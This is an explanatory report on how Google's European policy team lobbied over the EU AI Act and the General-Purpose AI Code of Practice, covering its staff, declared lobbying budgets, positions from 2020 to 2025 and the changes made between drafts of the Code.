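# Google's European policy team, the EU AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

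## Who speaks for Google in Brussels, and what the EU rules require

Google, an American technology company owned by Alphabet, develops the Gemini AI models and offers them to people and businesses across the European Union. The EU regulates such models through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes the law as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. The Commission drafts EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, amend and adopt them. Google's government affairs staff in Brussels, and in national capitals such as Berlin, put the company's case to lawmakers and officials.

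The AI Act states many duties in general terms. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI (GPAI) models such as Gemini, therefore organised the drafting of a more detailed document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary. Google signed it in July 2025, despite concerns it had stated publicly.

### The people and what they put their names to

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and Alphabet, is the most senior person who speaks for the company on EU rules. Evidence Action's *Kent Walker*, a short biography, lists legal matters, government affairs, content policy and responsible innovation as the work of the teams he oversees. He started out as a federal prosecutor and was Google's general counsel in 2018. He usually makes the statements that commit the whole company, and he announced in July 2025 that Google would sign the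 Code. Google's lawyers and lobbyists both answer to him, so he oversees the legal work on whether Google could accept the Code as well as the political work on what to ask for.

Karan Bhatia runs Google's government affairs worldwide. Google hired him in 2018 from General Electric, where he oversaw more than 100 government affairs staff in 35 countries, according to Axios' *Google hires GE’s Karan Bhatia as Global Head of Policy*. He had earlier been a deputy US Trade Representative, which is useful experience now that EU technology rules keep coming up in trade disputes. He still had the job at Google in January 2026, when he commented on a new head of lobbying for the US and Canada in Axios' *Google taps Sen. Todd Young chief for top government affairs role*. His European speeches are about Google's standing on the continent. At the EU Digital Summit, he pointed to seven data centres,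 13 cloud regions and six subsea cables in *Google’s enduring commitment to Europe*.

Debbie Weinstein is president of Google's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so she speaks as someone with products to sell. PYMNTS reported that she told a Bloomberg conference that unclear rules have real consequences for launches. Her example was AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows in response to searches, which the company held back in Europe for months and had not yet introduced in France. In her first public address in Brussels, Weinstein made the economic case for AI to business leaders and policymakers (*Building Europe’s AI future, together*, 2025). She made much the same case a year later in an interview for Euronews' *‘€1.2 trillion of economic potential’* (2026), arguing that regulation should promote the technology industry and not hinder it.

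Karen Massin leads Google's Brussels team and is responsible for daily contact with the EU institutions. Her profile, International Institute of Communications' *Karen Massin*, lists AI among her policy areas, along with privacy, cybersecurity, energy and several others. She once worked at the European Commission and later ran a public affairs consultancy in Brussels. She also sits on the boards of two trade associations, DOT Europe and ITI, and on a policy committee of a third, DigitalEurope. Those seats give Google a second way to take part in policy debates, because an association can make arguments on behalf of a whole industry that would sound self-interested from one company.

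As of 2024, Annette Kroeber-Riel was Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy in Europe, according to the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's speaker profile, *Annette Kroeber-Riel*. She is a lawyer who specialised in telecommunications and media and handled government relations across the EU for the technology companies Jamba! and VeriSign. She joined Google in 2007 as its first employee in Berlin, where she built the policy team for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and later the one for Central and Eastern Europe.

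Her biography also mentions extensive work on the industry's contribution to the EU Copyright Directive. The AI Act's copyright duty refers back to that directive, particularly its rule letting rights holders opt out of having their works mined for data. Someone who had worked on the directive would already have been familiar with the issues.

Recorded statements by Kroeber-Riel on the AI Act are hard to find in English or German, and her biography does not mention the law. Google's best-known statements on it appeared under Walker's name. They show what the company decided, but they are not evidence of what Kroeber-Riel thought or advised.

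It is also uncertain whether she still held the European post in December 2026. In February 2024, Google Germany named her as one of eight lobbyists in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, *Detailansicht*, 2024). Its June 2026 entry lists nine people, but not her (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). However, the register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, so a vice president for all of Europe could drop off it without changing jobs.

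Google also states positions under its own name alone in the German register. In the Bundestag's *Einsatz für innovationsfreundliche Ausgestaltung des KI-Durchführungsgesetzes* (2026), Google Germany said it wants the German law implementing the AI Act to provide innovation-friendly conditions, a coherent supervisory structure and a suitable route of appeal through the courts. It also wants Germany to avoid splitting powers between the federal government and the states.

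### Declared budgets, staff and meetings

Organisations that lobby the EU declare their budgets, staff and interests in its Transparency Register. Registration is voluntary, companies report spending in bands rather than exact sums, and each updates its entry on its own schedule. Most published figures come from campaign groups that favour stricter regulation, chiefly Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, which use the companies' own numbers.

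In October 2024, Transparency International EU's *Deep pockets open doors* ranked Google first among companies for lobbying spending, with a declared €5.75 million a year. A year later the figure was €4.5 million, which tied Google with the chipmaker Qualcomm for fifth place, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. Some of that fall may be due to the method, since the campaign groups count the lower end of each spending band. Google's earlier first place is also hard to reconcile with Cynthia Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, which gave Meta's 2025 budget as €10 million after a rise of €2 million. Meta's budget before the increase would have been €8 million, well above Google's.

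Google's declared budget grew by €1 million in the year to May 2026, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). If the €4.5 million was already in the register in May 2025, as the October figures for Amazon and Apple were, Google now declares about €5.5 million. This figure is inferred from two studies, not published by Google. It would put Google behind Meta (more than €10 million), Amazon (€9 million), Apple (€8 million) and Microsoft (€7 million).

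Google seems to have more access to the Commission than its budget would suggest. It had 35 meetings with high-level Commission officials between January and June 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Spends Over $8 Million Lobbying the EU Annually* (2025). Amazon had 43, Microsoft 36, Apple 29 and Meta 27. Google therefore had more of these meetings than Meta, with less than half of Meta's declared budget. The counts cover every subject, from competition cases to data protection, and don't show how many meetings dealt with AI.

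Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reported an estimate of 890 full-time lobbyists working on technology policy in Brussels in 2025, up from 699 in 2023. Of these, 437 held access badges for the European Parliament. A list of names is a poor measure of lobbying effort. Google's German declaration, which is separate from its EU one, lists nine lobbyists but 3.78 full-time equivalents for 2025, and spending of about €1.3 million.

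Digital industry spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. (AppleInsider printed €131 million for 2023, but the 33.6% growth rate it gives is correct only if the figure was €113 million.) The €151 million covers all 733 digital industry groups in the register (TechCentral.ie, 2025), including very small ones. The €73 million tech total that LobbyControl published in 2026 is lower because it covers only the 23 tech companies and associations that each declare €1 million or more. Those large spenders declared 57.8% more than in 2020.

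The ten biggest tech spenders, Google among them, declared €49 million in 2025. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together declared more than €35 million. On the October 2025 figures, Google accounted for roughly an eighth of the five companies' total and about 3% of the sector's. DigitalEurope is also one of the ten, so a company's own entry understates the money spent promoting positions it shares with others.

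LobbyControl argues that companies under-report their lobbying budgets, and nine corporate lobbies raised their figures after it and Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the register's secretariat in 2025. But the corrections added only €2.45 million, while reductions and deleted entries removed about €45 million. The declared budgets of well-known companies are probably the right order of magnitude, but small differences between them mean little.

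### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a model or system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Google is the provider of Gemini. Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit, with stricter rules for riskier uses. General-purpose AI models are hard to regulate this way because one model can serve thousands of uses. Chapter V therefore sets separate duties for these models, which apply however people later use them.

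Under Article 53, every provider of a GPAI model must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it, and hand this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for the opt-outs of rights holders;
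- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Under the Act, this means a large-scale risk from the most capable models, for example to public health, public security or fundamental rights, that can spread through the many products built on them.

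Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft.

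The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A provider whose model meets this threshold, or will meet it, has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, or change the threshold. Developers can estimate computation before training ends, but it is only a stand-in for capability, since a developer with better methods can reach the same capability with less computation.

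### The Code, the fines and the dates

Article 56 gives the AI Office the task of encouraging and facilitating codes of practice that explain how to meet these duties. Signing a code is voluntary. Under Article 53, a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has harmonised technical standards, while a provider that does not must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The duties are the same whether or not a company signs, and a signatory can still be found to have broken the law.

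The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter deals with matters such as how web crawlers treat opt-outs, and where rights holders can send complaints. Both are for all GPAI providers. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, and it is much the most demanding. A signatory commits to write a framework for managing risk, to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and to send the AI Office a report on each such model. It must look at four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. (The EU's separate transparency code of 2026 is about marking and labelling AI-generated content.)

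The Commission can fine a general-purpose AI provider that breaks the rules, intentionally or through negligence, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, so Google's maximum fine would be above $10 billion. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take into account commitments the company made under a code of practice, which is a modest reason to sign.

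These rules apply in stages. The duties in Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them with fines followed on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify digital laws. One amendment, which takes effect in December 2026, bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The Commission's proposal for those amendments did not change the three GPAI dates. Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code of Practice, days before the duties began to apply and a year before the Commission could impose fines.

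## 2020 to 2024: what Google asked for while the AI Act was written

The Commission started the process in February 2020 with a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options before there is a bill. It suggested rules for AI in high-risk sectors such as healthcare, energy and transport, and invited comments. Google sent a 45-page response that May, arguing that many existing laws already cover AI because they are technology-neutral. (The EU's rules on medical devices, for example, apply to diagnostic software however it works.) Google said lawmakers should look for specific problems those laws miss and address them with "practical, principles-based rules which build on existing legislation", as quoted by the Reuters journalist Foo Yun Chee.

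Foo's report and the company's own summary, Google's *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*, contain these main requests:

- **Scope:** a "more carefully nuanced" definition of high-risk AI.
- **Assessment before launch:** bodies that already review products, such as medical ones, should extend their procedures to AI. Google did not want a second, parallel system.
- **Uses with no existing review:** companies should assess themselves against official guidance and document the risks, with the possibility of more scrutiny after launch.
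- **Training data:** no mandatory requirements, which Google said would clash with privacy and copyright law.
- **Liability:** keep the current rules on who pays when AI causes harm.

Kent Walker praised the Commission's "proportionate, risk-based approach" in a statement carried by Business Insider India. Google supported some regulation but wanted little of it to be new. Its argument for relying on existing rules is strongest in medicine and transport, where authorities already check products before sale. Google thought high-risk uses not covered by such rules would probably be rare. But the Commission's later list of high-risk uses included hiring, education and migration, where no authority routinely inspects software before a customer buys it.

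### Who should carry the duties for a general-purpose model?

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, but it did not mention general-purpose AI. Google said the proposal struck "an appropriate balance", according to the New Statesman, but asked for a new legal category of "deployers" for businesses that put general-purpose AI to a particular use. Google would give deployers information to help them show compliance and would have no further obligations.

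Google also argued, in its *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*, that strict liability (liability without fault) could make developers pay for problems they did not know about and had no influence over. It gave the example of someone using an automatic translation system for medical advice, which the system was never meant for. It cited the proposed AI Act as another reason to leave liability law unchanged, because the Act's duties would already deal with many of the problems.

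Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool on a Google model to screen job candidates. Hiring is a high-risk use, so someone has to manage the risks, check the data for bias, document the system, arrange human oversight and show that the tool is accurate and secure.

If all those duties fall on the recruitment firm, it can do some of them well. It knows which jobs it is filling and what happens to a candidate with a low score. It can test the tool on past applications and have a recruiter review every rejection. But it can't see what data Google used to train the model, or retrain the model if it ranks women lower than equally qualified men. It can ask Google for help, work around the fault or stop using the product.

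If the duties fall on Google, the company can examine the training data, test the model for bias and correct it once for all customers. But it doesn't know the recruitment firm's selection criteria or whether anyone reads the rejected applications. It would also have to prepare for credit scoring, policing and every other high-risk use, even if most customers only wanted to summarise reports.

(The adopted Act uses the terms differently from Google. The recruitment firm is the provider of the screening tool, Google is the provider of the model, and an employer that uses the tool is the deployer.)

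Google's side bases its argument on knowledge of how the AI will be used. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the trade association DigitalEurope told the New Statesman that most deployers would not use general-purpose AI for high-risk purposes, and asked whether they should all have to meet the same requirements. She also cited estimates that bringing one piece of AI software into conformity would cost €100,000 to €300,000.

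The argument for putting duties on a model's maker is that companies downstream lack the access they would need to meet them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, said small companies downstream would very likely have neither the legal nor the practical ability to inspect or fix a model. Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cited a warning from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, that compliance could be too burdensome for small businesses and perhaps impossible. Edwards also said that neither side could easily meet one of the duties alone. The maker would struggle to guarantee that a customer could step in when a system went wrong, and the customer could do little about it without the maker.

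Neither argument justifies giving one company all the duties. The recruitment firm should be responsible for how it uses the tool, and Google for how it trained and tested the model. The information Google offered to share would have helped, but it wouldn't have been enough to fix a biased model.

### The Council's text and Google's objections

The Council changed its position several times. In November 2021, when Slovenia chaired it, a compromise text largely exempted makers of general-purpose AI. France, the next chair, proposed in May 2022 that these makers meet some of the high-risk requirements, assess their own compliance and give information to downstream companies. Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) leading its work on the Act, called this an improvement but wanted all the requirements to apply.

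Much of what is known about Google's response comes from documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through freedom of information requests. The group's February report, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), quoted Google telling the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers". In a paper dated 11 July 2022, Google said that general-purpose systems were not themselves high-risk and that the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

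Google had already made a similar argument in public. In April 2022 Marian Croak, a Google vice president in charge of responsible AI, said at a Politico event sponsored by Google that the law needed to distinguish better between the responsibilities of users, deployers and providers. Benifei also spoke at the event.

The same report covers lobbying by others. Microsoft argued in an open letter that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. BSA, a software trade association, organised a letter urging the EU to reject the proposals, and the US government sent its own objections. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign the BSA letter because it saw no benefit for small firms. These objections to the Act overlapped with Google's, but the documents don't show that Google directed them.

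Schyns also found that MEPs had recorded 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists by mid-January 2023. Google had 28, the most of any organisation, ahead of the consumer group BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. Most MEPs did not have to report meetings, and their assistants never had to, so the real totals were probably higher. Google did not respond to the group's request for comment.

The Council had adopted its position in December 2022. Its Article 4b covered general-purpose systems that could be used in high-risk ones, but it left the Commission to decide later, in an implementing act, how the requirements would apply. Schyns criticised this postponement and said the lobbying "appears to have had the desired effect". That is an inference, because the Council negotiated in private. The delay suited Google, but some governments had opposed covering general-purpose AI at all.

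The Council's text also exempted makers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions. Mozilla (2022) warned that this would let them avoid responsibility easily. In the recruitment example, Google could have ruled out use in hiring and left the firm to find another model or carry the burden itself. CCIA Europe (2023), a trade association to which Google belongs, asked lawmakers to keep the exemption. Google itself seems to have been less comfortable with it. Minutes quoted by Schyns show that the Commission described the option to Google and that it concerned the company. Schyns doesn't say why, but Google may not have wanted to rule out selling to hospitals, banks and employers.

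### The Parliament's text and Google's 2023 papers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while MEPs were still working on their text. In March 2023 Benifei and his co-rapporteur, Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that generate complex text without human oversight as high-risk. The Parliament dropped that idea. Its June 2023 position instead put duties on providers of "foundation models", a term for models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. These duties applied whatever the final product's risk category, as Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) explained. Providers would have to deal with foreseeable risks and register their models in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations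 for Foundation Models*.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, attributed the retreat from the high-risk label to lobbying. Google registered four meetings with MEPs in March that year. But conservative MEPs such as Axel Voss also objected publicly that the label would cover many harmless activities, and the report doesn't establish what changed the negotiators' minds.

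Google reported ten meetings on AI with European commissioners and their cabinets in 2023, more than any other organisation and only two fewer than all civil society groups together. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, met three commissioners in one day. He and one of them, Thierry Breton, announced a voluntary AI Pact to cover the period before the law applied.

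The Parliament, Council and Commission then began negotiating a common text. In a September paper to national governments, Google said the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. It wanted transparency duties limited to deepfakes, called copyright disclosure "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and objected to reporting on environmental impact.

By October the negotiators were considering extra tiers of duties, one for "very capable foundation models" and another for general-purpose systems "at scale". Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) recommended rejecting the "at scale" tier. Corporate Europe Observatory incorrectly reported that Google wanted to reject the tier for advanced models. For the most advanced models, Google proposed a code of practice drawn up by the Commission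 with industry and AI experts. If lawmakers insisted on an additional tier, Google wanted it to depend on a model's performance, with the details left to voluntary codes.

Google's main technical objection was to classifying models by the amount of computation used to train them. It said a threshold would treat two models trained with the same amount alike, even if only one developer had checked its data and tested for safety, and would miss smaller models that were dangerous. Google considered the number of users no better a measure, because millions of people might use one model for trivial tasks while a few officials used another for critical decisions. It preferred tests of what models can do, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

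The comparison with cars fits poorly with Google's other requests. Cars have to pass crash tests before they go on sale, and manufacturers don't make the final judgment on the results. Google called it disproportionate to require tests before launch or continuously afterwards, and opposed a general duty to let outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. It was willing to disclose how it ran such exercises but not the results. Some of its reasons were practical, such as the shortage of qualified testers, the lack of settled standards, and the risk that published weaknesses could help attackers. But performance tests that a company runs on its own models give regulators much less assurance than a crash test does.

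### The deal of December 2023

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy called for codes of conduct without initial sanctions, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that talks on the issue were still blocked on 27 November.

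The next day Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a compromise (Council of the EU, 2023). It combined binding duties for all general-purpose models with codes of practice that providers could use to show compliance. A model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and to have a significant market impact once it had 10,000 business users in the EU.

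The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) announced that negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on 9 December after three days of talks. The Parliament and Council formally approved the law in spring 2024, and it entered into force that August. The final text lowered the computation threshold to 10^25, so more models met it. But it requires providers to evaluate only models with systemic risk, whereas the November draft would have required every provider to evaluate its models.

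| What Google asked for in 2023 | What the adopted Act contains |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses | Duties for general-purpose models whatever their use |
| No thresholds based on computation or user numbers | A presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations; user numbers among the criteria for designating other models |
| A code of practice for the most advanced models | Codes for all general-purpose models, on top of binding duties |
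| No copyright disclosure for training data | A public summary of training content |
| No general requirement for external testing | Mandatory adversarial testing for systemic-risk models, with no explicit requirement to use outsiders |
| Voluntary labels and watermarks | Mandatory machine-readable marking of AI-generated content |

Google did not get its central request, which was for the law to regulate uses of AI and not the models. In the recruitment example, the firm has the high-risk duties for its screening tool, while Google has to document the model, give the firm information about it and meet the other duties for model providers. Corporate Europe Observatory had expected weaker rules for models. In February 2023 it thought strict obligations for general-purpose AI were highly unlikely, and in November it said Big Tech had largely succeeded in preventing the requirements that foundation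 models needed.

The code of practice is the clearest match between Google's requests and the law. Google proposed one several weeks before the Council's compromise included it, but so many others were pressing for codes that the timing is weak evidence of Google's influence. France and Germany supported codes because they hoped to protect two young AI companies, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Google had also wanted a code to determine which advanced models needed extra scrutiny, but lawmakers settled that in the Act and left the Code to specify how providers should assess and reduce the risks.

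## September 2024 to July 2025: the drafting of the Code and Google's decision to sign

Google and its critics continued to disagree over the Act during the drafting of the Code. The AI Office appointed 13 outside experts to write the text, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. The AI Office chose them partly for their independence, including having no financial interests at stake.

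The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and invited written comments on each. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reported 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The final text was published in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

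### Google's complaint and the provider workshops

In January 2025 Google told the Commission in a private meeting that it was concerned about the process because model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, made the remark public but argued that the developers had the best access of anyone. The report drew on interviews and leaked lobby papers.

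Nearly 400 organisations took part. Most could attend only plenaries and working group meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through an online platform and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings, but they could react with emojis.

Model providers could attend these meetings and also had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, made up nearly half of the invitation list. Sources told the campaign groups that other participants never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

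Google was right about the numbers. If 15 companies were nearly half of those invited, there were a little over 30 providers, less than a tenth of the organisations involved. But a small group that can talk directly to the drafters may have more influence than a large one that votes on questions. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had used the same channels. His account is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own timetable. Its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* scheduled working group meetings for one week in January and a separate round for providers the following week.

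It made sense to hold some workshops for providers, because these companies would have to carry out the measures and knew which tests were practical. It is less clear why other groups had to wait so long for something similar. In March, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, said civil society got one workshop, at which the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

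The pace also favoured organisations with large policy teams. The second draft appeared on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted that some participants praised the openness of the process but found its speed and technical content a barrier.

In June 2025, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, the former Commission official Paul Nemitz and the policy researcher Amin Oueslati made the more serious accusation that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They did not name the companies, so their article is not evidence that Google was one of them.

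The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Wavestone had worked with Google Cloud, Accenture, which owned Intellera, described itself as a key partner of Google, among others, and Google was a corporate member of CEPS. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, which could affect what the drafters noticed. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

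### Public criticism in February 2025

In February, when the second draft was under discussion, Kent Walker called the Code a "step in the wrong direction", and Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said it imposed "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements" (both quoted in GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*). On 4 February, Kaplan also came out against signing the Code, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025). Google cast doubt on its participation but did not rule it out.

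Because the Code was voluntary, these doubts gave the companies some leverage. A code that the largest developers rejected would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil society participant told the campaign groups that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

### Discrimination as a systemic risk

The second draft listed five systemic risks that every signatory with a model in that class would have to assess. For each risk, the signatory would have to define a level it considered unacceptable. Four of the risks were much the same as the mandatory risks in the final Code. The fifth was "large-scale, illegal discrimination". *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) gave the example of one model passing on illegal discriminatory patterns to many products built on it.

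Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become an optional risk. The requests were in lobby papers sent to EU governments and seen by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The third draft of the Code made the change. A provider had to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

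The drafters said such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT, a digital rights group, disputed this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Many products built on a powerful model are not high-risk systems, so the Act's rules on bias in high-risk systems would not apply to them. Where the rules do apply, they fall on a company that may be unable to correct the model, like the recruitment firm in the earlier example.

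However, the drafters had a legal argument. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and far less capable software can also discriminate. The second draft attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, rather than its capabilities. CDT replied that capabilities and propensities can be connected, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers.

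The final text left discrimination off the mandatory list, but signatories must still draw on a set of examples that includes risks to non-discrimination when they identify the systemic risks their model poses, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A provider that identifies discrimination as a systemic risk must analyse it and set criteria for accepting it. In the third draft, from March, defined risk levels had been optional for everything off the main list, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*. The final version is therefore somewhat stricter, but the provider still makes the first judgment on whether the risk is systemic.

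### Checks on other people's datasets

Developers train models partly on data that others have collected. The second draft would have required Google to carry out "copyright due diligence" before buying a dataset from, for example, a firm that had copied articles from newspaper websites. Google would have had to seek assurances that the firm had complied with EU copyright law and judge whether they were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, Google would have had to assess the dataset from its description and a random sample, without having to check every work.

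Google and Microsoft objected that under the draft's copyright measures they would have to prove they had followed the law, when it is normally for others to prove a breach. The objection has some merit, since a rights holder who sues normally has to show that someone used the work. But authors seldom know what is in a training dataset, and the developer is much better placed to find out.

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) reduced the check to whether the seller's web crawlers followed robots.txt, the file that sets out what automated visitors may collect from a website. Google would have had to make reasonable efforts to find this out, and looking at the seller's website could have been enough. The law firm Slaughter and May, in its comparison of the drafts, *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, identified this as a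 material narrowing of the commitment.

The final copyright chapter contains no such check. It states only that copyright law still applies when a signatory uses content that third parties scraped (Peukert and Castets-Renard, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The newspapers could still sue Google over the articles, but Google would not break the Code by failing to ask where they came from. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry pointed out the missing safeguard.

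### Did lobbying cause the changes?

The timing is consistent with the campaign groups' account. Google asked for both changes while the second draft was open for comment, and the third draft moved closer to Google's position on both. The final text moved closer still on datasets.

The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or that both copied from a common source such as a trade association. It doesn't show that the drafters acted on the companies' request. Stronger evidence of that would be the companies' language or reasoning in the new draft, or a record of the drafters discussing the request.

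Other pressures pointed the same way:

- **Other businesses:** Meta was threatening not to sign. The employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter in a document sent to the Swedish government.
- **The US government:** Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology rules in Paris on 11 February, a month before the third draft. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, told Fortune (2025) that he thought there was pressure from the United States. The US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter against the Code, but the press reported it only in late April. It is better evidence of pressure on the final text than on the March draft.
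- **The Commission's own priorities:** Ursula von der Leyen's second Commission had promised to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in February that the Code would not create "any extra burden". She denied that US pressure was behind the Commission's softer approach to technology rules and said the aim was to encourage innovation and investment.

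The chairs described themselves as independent and attributed the revisions to feedback from all sides. They did not say that lobbying had changed their minds. In December they had warned that significant changes were likely before the third draft. In July the chairs of the safety chapter spoke of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

Their explanation is more convincing on discrimination than on datasets, because on discrimination they gave a reason that the Act's definition supports. Peukert and Castets-Renard said the third draft kept the core of the earlier copyright text "in a simplified and clearer form". But the draft also changed the substance of one measure, replacing an assessment of copyright compliance with a question about robots.txt.

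Some revisions went against what the companies wanted. Between March and July the copyright chapter became stricter in several places. Signatories had been asked to make "reasonable efforts" to avoid crawling piracy sites, but now had to commit to excluding sites that European courts or authorities had recognised as persistent infringers. They also had to commit to complying with machine-readable opt-outs other than robots.txt that met certain standards, rather than just making "best efforts" to respect them. The final safety chapter also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their models, with an exception for models that are similarly safe to ones already assessed. Google had opposed a general duty of this kind in 2023.

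The third draft kept the ban on copyright-infringing uses, except for open-source models. It weakened a different commitment, replacing best efforts to stop models from reproducing protected works with reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. The campaign groups overstated this change when they wrote that the weaker wording had replaced the ban.

Industry lobbying probably weakened the check on datasets, since insiders saw the most resistance from companies on copyright and the drafters gave no substantive reason for weakening it. On discrimination, lobbying may have drawn attention to a legal problem that the drafters would have had to face anyway. Google's effect cannot be separated from that of Microsoft, Meta and the trade associations in either case.

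### What Walker said when Google signed

On 30 July 2025 Google announced its decision in a short post, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. Stieffatre's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* attributes the post to Walker. The post says that the final Code "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than the first version did, but warns that the Act and the Code could still slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Walker named three concerns but no specific provisions, so matching them to the text takes some guesswork.

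**Departures from EU copyright law.** The Code's copyright chapter repeatedly states that it does not change EU copyright law, but it adds commitments, such as handling complaints from rights holders and using technical safeguards against infringing output. These are ways to meet the Act's requirement for a copyright policy, and a company can propose others.

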